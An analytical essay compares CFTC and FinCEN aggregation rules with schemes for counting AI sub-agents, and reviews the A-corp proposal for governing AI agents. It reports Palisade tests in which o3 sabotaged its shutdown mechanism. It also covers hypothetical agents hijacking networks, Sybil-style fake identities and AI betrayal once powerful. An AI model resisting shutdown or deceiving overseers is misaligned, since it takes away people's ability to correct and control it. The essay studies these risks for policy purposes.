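The CFTC regulates futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a later date for a price agreed now. Exchanges send the CFTC daily totals of the contracts held through each clearing member, a firm that settles trades for itself and its customers. In an example on the CFTC's website, a fictitious firm's customers have 2,450 contracts to buy corn. The CFTC can't tell from such totals whether the contracts belong to one trader or to hundreds, or whether one trader holds many contracts through each of two firms.

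The CFTC therefore also collects daily reports on large traders. A broker has to report any customer whose position in a single contract month reaches a set level. That level ranges from 25 contracts to over 1,000, depending on the market. When a new account gets that large, the broker files a form identifying it, and the CFTC can ask the trader to fill in a longer one. The forms show who controls the trading and whether the account is linked to others. If the account belongs to a trader the CFTC already knows, staff add it to that trader's other accounts.

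The US Code of Federal Regulations treats all of a trader's accounts as one account when determining whether the trader has reached the reporting level. But a broker sees only the accounts its customers hold with it. If the level is 100 contracts and a trader has 60 with each of three brokers, no broker sees a reportable position, although the trader has 180 contracts in total.

The CFTC can notice this by comparing the brokers' reports, which usually cover 70–90% of all open contracts, with the exchange's totals. It asks questions if a clearing member has a very large position but reports few or no large traders. It can also demand information directly from a trader. It seldom does this, but finds it useful when someone trades through many firms.

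### Who counts as one trader

For some commodities, the CFTC also limits how many contracts one person may hold or control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* sets out which accounts are added together toward that limit.

A trader who owns 10% or more of a company must count all of the company's contracts as their own. If a trader holds 700 contracts and owns a tenth of a company that holds 400, the trader's total is 1,100. This rule prevents traders from setting up a company to hold contracts above their limit. It can also count contracts against an investor who doesn't know what the company is trading.

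Accounts are added together when the same person controls their trading, even if that person doesn't own them. A manager who trades 600 contracts for each of two clients has a total of 1,200. Without this test, a trader could get around a limit by keeping half of a position in a cousin's account. The test might also catch an innocent party, such as a broker who has formal power over a customer's account but leaves all the decisions to somebody else.

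Two traders with 600 contracts each also count as one person if they act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding", even if neither owns or controls anything of the other's. This stops allies from splitting a position, but an implied understanding can be hard to tell from coincidence. For example, two traders who follow the same newsletter may buy the same contracts on the same morning.

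The exemptions cover many innocent cases. A passive investor in a fund usually doesn't have to count the fund's positions, and a broker can leave out accounts that someone else directs if it keeps only the control it needs to supervise them. An owner of 10% or more of a company can leave out the company's positions if the two trade independently. They must not know each other's trading decisions or share the employees who make them, and they must use separately developed trading systems. They also need written procedures, including separate physical locations, to prevent each from learning about the other's trades.

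To use this last exemption, the owner files a notice in which a senior officer certifies that the conditions hold. The notice takes effect as soon as the owner submits it. The CFTC can later ask for evidence and withdraw the exemption, so the process is quick but relies a good deal on officers to certify honestly.

A person who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" has to add them up, even if an exemption would otherwise apply. Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, reports that CFTC staff have extended a policy of not requiring this unless someone wilfully circumvents the limits. The test was apparently too broad to be practical.

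Exchanges can also use a softer rule called position accountability, instead of a limit or alongside one. If a trader passes the accountability level, the exchange can require them to provide information about the position, stop adding to it, or reduce it. Passing the level isn't itself a violation, which makes this rule similar to the flag and pause in the 2024 proposal.

### Cash deposits in one day

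US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under the *Aggregation* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's US branches count together.

Weekend deposits count towards the next business day. A shop that deposits $4,000 on Saturday, $4,000 on Sunday and $3,000 on Monday therefore counts as having deposited $11,000 on Monday. The shop has done nothing wrong, and the only consequence is that the bank files a report.

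With a fixed window, someone can easily avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids people to structure their transactions to evade the report. But applying this rule requires establishing why someone split the money, which is much harder than establishing a daily total.

*Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), says that a bank should not add together two companies' cash transactions just because they have the same owner. The bank should presume that the companies are independent unless it learns otherwise in the ordinary course of business. Signs that they are not independent include sharing employees and an address, or repeatedly using one company's account to pay the other's expenses.

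In one of FinCEN's examples, two companies have the same owner and address and repeatedly mix their money. An employee of one deposits $6,000 and an employee of the other deposits $5,000 on the same day, so the bank has to report $11,000. If the companies were independent, the bank would have nothing to report. The position limits have the opposite default, combining a company with a 10% owner unless an exemption applies.

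### A threshold of 50 sub-agents

Suppose a company that hosts agents wants to flag anyone with more than 50 sub-agents. One customer's agent launches four sub-agents, each of which launches 12, for a total of 4 + 48 = 52. Another customer starts five separate agents with 12 sub-agents each, for a total of 60. The rule might count them in any of these ways:

| What the rule adds up | One agent with 4 sub-agents, and 12 under each | Five separate agents with 12 sub-agents each |
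|---|---:|---:|
| Direct children of each originating agent | 4 | 12 |
| All descendants of each originating agent | 52 | 12 |
| All sub-agents of one operator | 52 | 60 |

Counting by operator is the only way to catch both. It would also be consistent with the financial rules, which apply a position limit to a person rather than an account.

Customers could evade even that count. The customer with 52 sub-agents could start the four middle agents by hand instead of having another agent launch them. Those four would then be originating agents, leaving 48 sub-agents and no flag, for almost the same work. If the rule counted every agent, the total would fall only from 53 to 52. A threshold meant for sub-agents should therefore probably include the agents at the top.

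Control seems the most useful of the financial tests here. It would combine the five separate agents because one customer directs them all, and nobody would have to read their messages to find that out. The rule would have to define control carefully, though. The hosting company can shut down every customer's agents, and if that counted as control, the company itself would always be over 50. The exemption for brokers suggests counting each agent toward the total of whoever decides what it does.

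A test of agreement would cover two operators who run 30 agents each and divide one job between them. It could also cover a buyer and a supplier whose agents merely exchange orders, since they have an agreement even though each is pursuing its own business. The test would therefore need to require a common plan, and somebody would have to look for evidence of one.

Shared ownership alone is a poor reason to add agents together. If the 10% rule applied to agents, an investor with a tenth of three start-ups that run 20 agents each would be counted as having 60 agents without having directed any of them. FinCEN's approach is better suited to agents, because under it a shared owner is only a reason for the bank to look for other links.

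Using the same model is an even weaker link between agents. The test for identical strategies combines only accounts that one person holds or controls, so two strangers who trade alike are counted separately. An equivalent test for agents would combine one operator's copies of a model, but not the copies used by everyone on Claude Code.

Large organisations are harder to treat fairly. If 300 employees each run an agent with one sub-agent, their employer has 300 sub-agents, even though no group of them is working on a large task. The conditions for independent trading could be adapted to let such groups count separately. For example, a company could certify that different people direct the groups and that the groups share no memory, files or message channels. Without such an exemption, a threshold of 50 would mostly flag big employers.

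### Running at once or launched in a day

The rule also needs a time window. Position limits restrict what a trader holds at any one time, while the cash rule adds up what passes through a bank in a day. A rule for agents could count either those running at once or those launched in a day.

An operator who runs 12 sub-agents at a time and replaces them every hour launches 60 in five hours, which only a daily count of launches would flag. If another operator launches 60 on Monday and leaves them running until Friday, the daily count includes them on Monday but is zero for the rest of the week.

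A daily limit that resets at midnight can also be evaded in the same way as the cash rule. If the limit were 50, an operator could launch 40 sub-agents at 11:55 p.m. and 40 more at 12:05 a.m., for a total of 80 in ten minutes. Counting launches over the previous 24 hours would prevent this without anyone having to investigate the operator's motives.

Using both counts would be sensible, for different purposes. The number of agents running is the better trigger for a pause, because a pause can stop those agents, and a resumed sub-agent counts again as soon as it starts working. The number launched in a day is better suited to a report. It includes work done in many small rounds, but it is also high for an operator who prefers to start a new agent for every small job.

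### Who would do the adding

If an operator put 20 agents with each of three hosting companies, a rule like the one for cash would miss the total of 60, because each company would act only on what it knew. Under a system like the CFTC's, the companies would report to a central office that combined the accounts. The reporting level would have to be well below 50, perhaps 10 agents, or the office would not hear about any of the three groups.

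Such an office would hold sensitive information, which it could protect in a similar way to the CFTC. The CFTC assigns traders confidential identification numbers, and the law forbids it to publish an individual's positions except in limited circumstances, so the public sees only totals. An office for agents would need to know who controlled each account and how many agents were running, but not what the agents were working on.

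The comparison with futures fails in two ways. A futures trade has to go through a clearing member, but people can run agents on their own machines. The CFTC can also check brokers' reports against the exchange's totals, but nobody has a total for all agents, so an office that received reports of 40,000 agents couldn't tell whether another 40,000 were missing.

Futures contracts are also easier to add up than agents. The position rules convert options into an equivalent number of futures, based on how much an option's value changes with the price of the underlying contract. There is no accepted way to convert agents with different permissions into a common unit.

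### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

The number of AI agents on a site can be far larger than the number of people behind them. One example is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the company found the site's database exposed to anyone on the internet, and that it listed 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

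The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had, because the site didn't limit how fast anyone could register them. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he had his own agent register a million users. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* gives an earlier figure of 500,000 for the same experiment. Moltbook reported over 1.6 million agents by 5 February. If that total included all of Nagli's million, the remaining 600,000 would average about 35 for each of the 17,000 owners. His experiment alone would then have raised the average from well below a threshold of 50 to well above it.

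*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that only about 185,000 of the registered agents, or some 12%, posted or commented during the period it covers. That is roughly 11 active agents per owner, although the counts of agents and owners don't come from exactly the same dates.

Some of the active accounts may hardly have been agents, since Moltbook couldn't tell an agent's post from a person's. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined the timing of posts by 9,838 accounts. Agents on OpenClaw, the program behind many of them, activate at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Only 15.3% posted regularly enough for Li to class them as autonomous, while 54.8% appeared to be influenced by people. This evidence is indirect, but accounts with irregular timing also tended to return first when the site reopened after a shutdown, which supports it.

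A few accounts can matter far more than a large number of registrations. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all the comments, with timing coordinated to within a second. A limit on comments would have flagged this group, but no plausible limit on the number of agents would have. The four accounts' share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the Moltbook figures as evidence of fabricated identities in its discussion of Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many to fake a consensus or a reputation. Position limits are meant to stop the opposite kind of evasion. An operator facing a threshold of 50 agents, for example, would want its 60 agents to look like several small, unrelated groups. Linking accounts to whoever controls them would help against both kinds of deception.

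The database shows many Moltbook accounts per owner, but registering an account isn't the same as launching an agent, so it doesn't show how many of the agents were sub-agents. The size of any delegation trees is also unknown.

### Thresholds in AI law

The best-known size thresholds in AI law are based on training computation and developer revenue, so launching more sub-agents doesn't bring a company closer to them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which brings extra duties for its provider. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

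SB 53's aggregation test combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under common control with it. Otherwise, a large company could stay under the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. The same wording could be adapted to add up agents, but the law applies it only to revenue.

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI and the work on agent identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are both voluntary, so a number in either would be a recommendation, not a legal limit. There is no confirmed case of the EU, California, Singapore or NIST setting a count of sub-agents or a test for combining them, but one may exist.

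## A legal proposal to count AI agents by owner and by goal

Position limits and cash reports apply to a person, so they work only once someone has identified that person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law has no good way to identify AI agents, and they propose a new kind of company to make this possible. Arbel and Salib are law professors and Goldstein is a philosopher. They want the law to penalise AI agents themselves as well as the people behind them, which goes well beyond the financial rules.

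### One request and at least 18 agents

The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A user's Claude app offers to speed up the home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The Claude agent launches 17 copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small Qwen agents examines the router and nearby networks, and Amazon's Alexa coordinates with the group.

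Three months later, the FBI arrives. The home network has been illegally using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it. The Qwen agents, which had consulted an outside mapping service called MeshBoost, no longer exist.

How many AI agents were involved depends on what counts as one:

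| Unit | Count | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | At least three: Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen | The 18 Claudes count as one agent, together with every stranger's Claude |
| Instance | 18 Claudes, plus an unknown number of others | Copies doing one job count as separately as copies working for rivals |
| Conversation with the user | One for the original request | If the user opens a new chat to investigate, that Claude counts as a different agent |

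None of these counts shows who approved the route. The problem gets harder over time, because a long-running agent may receive a new model version, new instructions and new memories, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. If an agent splits into two copies with the same history, each has an equal claim to be the original.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. One is thin identity, which means tying each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. In one version of their example, a criminal tricks GPT-7 into building a network of hijacked machines, GPT-7 launches 15 Qwen agents to help, and a Claude agent with no part in the scheme falls into their trap. Thin identity would let investigators look beyond Claude and its user and find the criminal.

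Thick identity means identifying units with stable, coherent goals. A unit might be a single instance, all 18 Claudes, or a mixed group of Claude and GPT agents. Once the law can identify a unit, penalties such as taking away money the unit needs can give it a reason to behave.

The argument for penalising agents starts with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. It may be right to hold Walmart liable, especially if a manager could have prevented the killings. But a legal system that could punish only Walmart would be absurd, because the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. Users are often in Walmart's position because they can't foresee or check everything an agent does, and they may also be abroad, bankrupt or dead.

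However, a murderer can fear prison, and it's less clear what an AI agent has to lose. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents already change their methods when one approach becomes slow or expensive, and they built an online simulation in which models respond to changing penalties. This is reasonable evidence that a model takes account of a penalty someone describes to it, but much weaker evidence that an agent in the middle of a long task would look up the legal risks for itself and stop.

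### Why the penalty has to follow the goal

Even an agent that responds to penalties will ignore one imposed on the wrong agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong.

Suppose Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Then punishing Anna, however severely, gives Betty no reason to stop, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents and punish Betty.

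Now suppose each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her property before a court can take it. Punishing only one twin fails again, this time because the other keeps acting for both. The law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

The same applies to copies of Claude. If two copies each care only about booking their own user's flight, a penalty for one won't influence the other. If all 18 Claudes in the story want the same faster connection, shutting down one leaves 17 to finish the job. Knowing the model and the number of instances isn't enough to tell which case applies. Real groups may not fit either case. Most of the copies that attacked Hugging Face worked for the group, but at least one refused.

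Developers have a similar problem when they try to stop models from resisting shutdown. In tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. That may be right, but the warning also made the shutdown sound permanent, which alone could have had the same effect.

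### The algorithmic corporation

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and would normally risk only what they had invested. A sale of the company would take effect only once it was on the public record.

When the owners set up an A-corp, they give a leading AI agent its private key, a secret code for signing the company's actions. A public registry lists the matching public key, which lets anyone check the signature. The leading agent can sign any contract and spend all of the company's money. It can also issue tokens that allow other agents to do less. In the home-network story, the tokens might work like this:

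| Agent | What its token allows |
|---|---|
| Claude instance 1 | Inspect the network settings, but not change them |
| Claude instance 5 | Look into outside services, but not pay for them |
| Claude instance 12 | Spend up to $100 |
| GPT-7 | Read the settings and give advice |

If instance 12 tried to spend $150, the seller's software would refuse the purchase because the token didn't cover it. If a permitted purchase later caused trouble, investigators could trace the token to the key, the company and its owners.

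This resembles the delegation tokens that engineers have proposed, but adds a strict legal rule that any action with a valid certificate counts as the A-corp's own. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp couldn't make that argument about a sub-agent.

A more serious problem is that, under the proposal, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it bears the A-corp's certificate. That works for contracts, because a supplier can reject an unsigned order. But an agent can log in to a neighbour's router with the factory password without showing anyone a certificate. Taken literally, the rule would clear the A-corp of this crime, which is the paper's opening example.

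Arbel and colleagues recognise that some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never get a chance to check a certificate. They also expect some agents to lie about who they are, and some businesses to prefer not to ask. They therefore want the law eventually to require agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and businesses to check their registration. A business that failed to check might share the liability. They would also consider a narrower requirement for fields such as finance, healthcare and driving. But registration wouldn't show which agent carried out a break-in, so investigators would still need ordinary evidence.

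### How scarce resources might produce a common goal

The registry provides thin identity by recording the owners. The claim about thick identity is bolder, because nobody would examine the agents' goals or even count the agents. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI agents pursue goals.
2. Almost any goal takes resources, above all computing power, because an agent can't run without it.
3. Agents hold resources through an A-corp, and courts can seize the A-corp's property.
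4. The agent with the key will therefore give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
5. If it chooses badly, the agents will spend the money on conflicting projects until the A-corp fails.
6. The A-corps that survive will mostly act as if each had one coherent goal, so the threat of losing property will deter them.

Suppose the Claude with the key has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another Claude has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul agent could at first let the Copenhagen agent only research car services to the airport, then give it more power as it earned trust. It could also let the Copenhagen agent use a small share of the company's resources for that agent's own purposes, as a kind of wage. The Copenhagen agent would accept because it can't do anything without resources.

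This argument is attractive because no judge would have to decide whether two copies of Claude are the same agent. Human companies also work a little like this, since founders are careful about who can withdraw the company's money.

### Premises that lack evidence

Nobody has run an A-corp, so there is no direct evidence that its agents would settle on a common goal. The best support for the first premise comes from Gervais and Nay (2026), who oppose legal personhood for AI. In *The Phantom Agent*, they had an agent build a small web server with a login system while the test environment produced four kinds of fault, including missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective in 50 trials. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of fault occurred at once, apparently because it abandoned its approach and tried a new one.

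This shows an agent sticking to the task it was given. It doesn't show that the agent would protect a company's money or recognise which other agents share its goals. Several other premises are also doubtful:

- **Agents can judge goals.** The agent with the key has to know what it wants and what its sub-agents want. Arbel and colleagues cite early research on whether models can report their own inner states, but concede that agents may get this wrong.
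- **The property matters to the agents.** The profits belong to the human owners, who could take them and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the money, but an instance that runs for two minutes still has little to lose.
- **Agents can't easily get resources elsewhere.** An agent could run on its user's own computer or use stolen credentials. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer A-corps, because they can enforce a contract with one, but a seller who gets the money in advance may not care.
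- **Harmful companies fail.** Agents that work against each other waste money, but agents that cooperate on a fraud may make it. If a fraud earns $10,000 and leads to a $50,000 penalty one time in 20, the average penalty is $2,500, so companies that commit it will tend to grow.

*The Static Agent Assumption*, a direct reply to the proposal, makes the related objection that weak companies may fail too slowly to prevent harm, so their failure only puts a price on the harm afterwards. The reply also argues that an agent's goals can shift during a single task, in which case a penalty designed for an agent with stable goals will not work. It warns that compulsory A-corps would be hard to abolish and gives them a projected score of 0.75 on an index of constitutional lock-in, which seems too exact given that no A-corps exist.

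The reply would instead trace responsibility to the decision that gave the agent its harmful objective. It would keep the registry, which is sensible because a list of owners and keys is useful whatever we learn about agents' goals.

### The objections that Arbel and colleagues answer

One objection is that the proposal treats software as if it were human, when people respond to penalties because they feel fear and pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that their claim is only about behaviour. They point out that even bacteria change direction in response to nearby nutrients and toxins, and nobody has to suppose that bacteria are afraid. This answers the philosophical objection well, but it does not show that agents will respond to legal penalties.

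Another objection is that an AI agent might behave well until it is powerful enough to betray people, and that owning property would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that property in an A-corp is visible, so courts can seize it, and that an agent that can get rich lawfully has less reason to rebel. They add that other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have reasons to defend it, and that the methods A-corps develop for monitoring sub-agents could help people monitor AI agents.

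The first reply is weak because the objection concerns a time when the agent may be able to defy the courts. The hope that other A-corps would resist depends on their having different goals. If copies of one model ran most of them, they might share the same goals and be willing to let any one of them win. Arbel and colleagues mention that governments could require more variety in how developers train models, which would help if it produced models with different goals.

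The last objection is that A-corps could grow so rich that people gradually lose control of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will go to someone anyway, perhaps a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that voters could keep AI out of critical industries. These safeguards depend on governments remaining independent of the richest companies, which the design of the A-corp does nothing to ensure.

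### Holding people and firms responsible instead

Gervais and Nay think the law doesn't need to treat AI systems as legal persons. In their view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when deciding whether the company that deployed it is liable, without holding the system itself responsible.

The law already handles animals in a similar way. An owner who knows that a dog is dangerous can be liable if it bites someone, and no court has to decide what the dog intended. AI systems are easier in one respect, because a court can examine how people designed them.

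Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers choose the training and objectives, deployers choose the safeguards, integrators decide how the system fits into a company's work, and users decide whether to rely on it. Where fault is too hard to prove, compulsory insurance or a shared fund could pay the victims. If a company controlled a system but can't reconstruct what the system did, a court could hold that against the company, which would give companies a strong reason to keep the records that thin identity depends on.

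They also worry that legal personhood would let people shift the blame. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also warns that software doesn't become an agent in the legal sense just because it looks and acts like one.

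The two camps are closer than they seem, because the legal person in an A-corp is the company, which still has human owners. Gervais and Nay note that several US states already allow AI systems to run limited liability companies. In practice, the two approaches differ most clearly when the money runs out.

If an A-corp with $5,000 causes $200,000 of damage, the victim can collect only $5,000 from the company. To get more, the victim has to show, for instance, that the owners gave the company too little money for its risks, used it for fraud or ordered the harmful act. If a court instead attributes the agent's conduct to the business that deployed it, the victim can claim the full $200,000 from that business.

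Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nobody, though they would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it. But liability also exists to compensate victims, and owners who might have to pay the full $200,000 would have a reason to buy insurance or leave a risky agent switched off. Attribution to people and firms therefore seems the better default whenever there is a solvent firm to sue.

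The case for holding an agent itself liable is strongest when no person or firm is left to sue, but an A-corp must have a human owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) addresses ownerless agents more directly and would allow a form of legal personhood for the agent itself. It draws an analogy with maritime law, under which authorities can arrest a ship and a court can hear a claim against it. The analogy is limited because an agent, unlike a ship, may have copies running in several countries at once.

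### Harm that involves several companies

Attributing harm to people also gets harder when agents from different companies work together. In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan imagines that company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. The combination, which no person chose, causes harm. Product liability law has rules for faulty components, but they assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, whereas here an agent selects them while it works.

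California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle how three such companies should share the blame. Lee and colleagues note that defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. X could therefore argue that Y's agent caused the harm.

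Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every hand-over between agents and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing the liability. For a loss of $90,000, her options would work roughly as follows:

- **Joint and several liability:** The victim can collect the whole $90,000 from any company that is liable, and that company has to recover the others' shares.
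- **Proportional fault:** Each company pays its own share, perhaps $50,000, $30,000 and $10,000, which the court can't work out without good records.
- **A presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer:** X bears the main responsibility unless it can show why it shouldn't.

The presumption is attractive because the victim knows where to start, and X may be able to control which agents its own agent calls. But the presumption would be unfair if X only supplied a general-purpose agent and a customer connected it to Y's agent. In that case, it would be better to start with the customer.

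An A-corp registry would meet only part of Srinivasan's demand for identity, because it lists an agent's owners but not its developer. The developer may be the party that matters in a dispute over a badly designed agent.

### Argentina's bill

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to reform the country's companies law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that President Javier Milei wants the bill to allow companies run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. This goes further than the A-corp, but The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) notes that a human would still have to answer for the debts.

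Arbel and colleagues responded in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They approve of the bill's general idea and of making the company pay for its agents' harms. But the bill only requires the company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. Without a registry, keys and disclosure of the owners, a victim may be unable to find out which company's agent caused the harm.

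The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026), Milei replied that corporate personhood would give victims identifiable assets to claim. He also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument that AI can't be sent to prison but would do anything to avoid bankruptcy. If AI systems are that averse to bankruptcy, he suggested, the companies they run will probably be more cautious than those run by people.

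That rests on the same untested premise as the argument about scarce resources. The opposite effect is also possible. An AI system determined to keep its company alive might gamble when bankruptcy is close, because the company has little left to lose and limited liability would leave others with much of the cost.

### What a threshold rule would gain

The main benefit of A-corps for a rule with a threshold is that each one is a registered unit with a number and known owners. That unit stays the same when an agent replaces its sub-agents or resumes old ones, so counting A-corps is better than counting instances.

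But the scheme counts companies rather than agents, despite the paper's title. An A-corp with one agent and an A-corp with 10,000 would each appear once in the registry. A regulator who wanted to flag any A-corp with more than 50 agents could count the tokens it had issued, but several agents might use the same token. A threshold based on the A-corp's property or spending would be easier to set. Arbel and colleagues suggest something close to this when they mention licences that would tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthy behaviour.

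An owner could also stay below the threshold by splitting agents between companies. With a threshold of 50, someone with 90 agents could register two A-corps and put 45 in each. Arbel and colleagues think it unlikely that agents would multiply companies, because each one costs money to register and fund and makes internal work more awkward. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But avoiding the threshold in this example takes only one extra company. If registering and funding it costs $500 and the duties above the threshold cost $20,000, the owner saves $19,500. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe how people hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries.

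The registry would make the simplest cases easy to catch, because a regulator could add up all the A-corps with the same owner, as with a futures trader's accounts. It is harder to penalize two A-corps whose agents share a goal, because each agent is content for the other to achieve it. If a court fines one company, the other can carry on, and may already have received the first one's money. Courts can reverse a transfer that a debtor made to avoid paying, but only after somebody notices that the two companies are working together, which the registry won't show if they have different owners.
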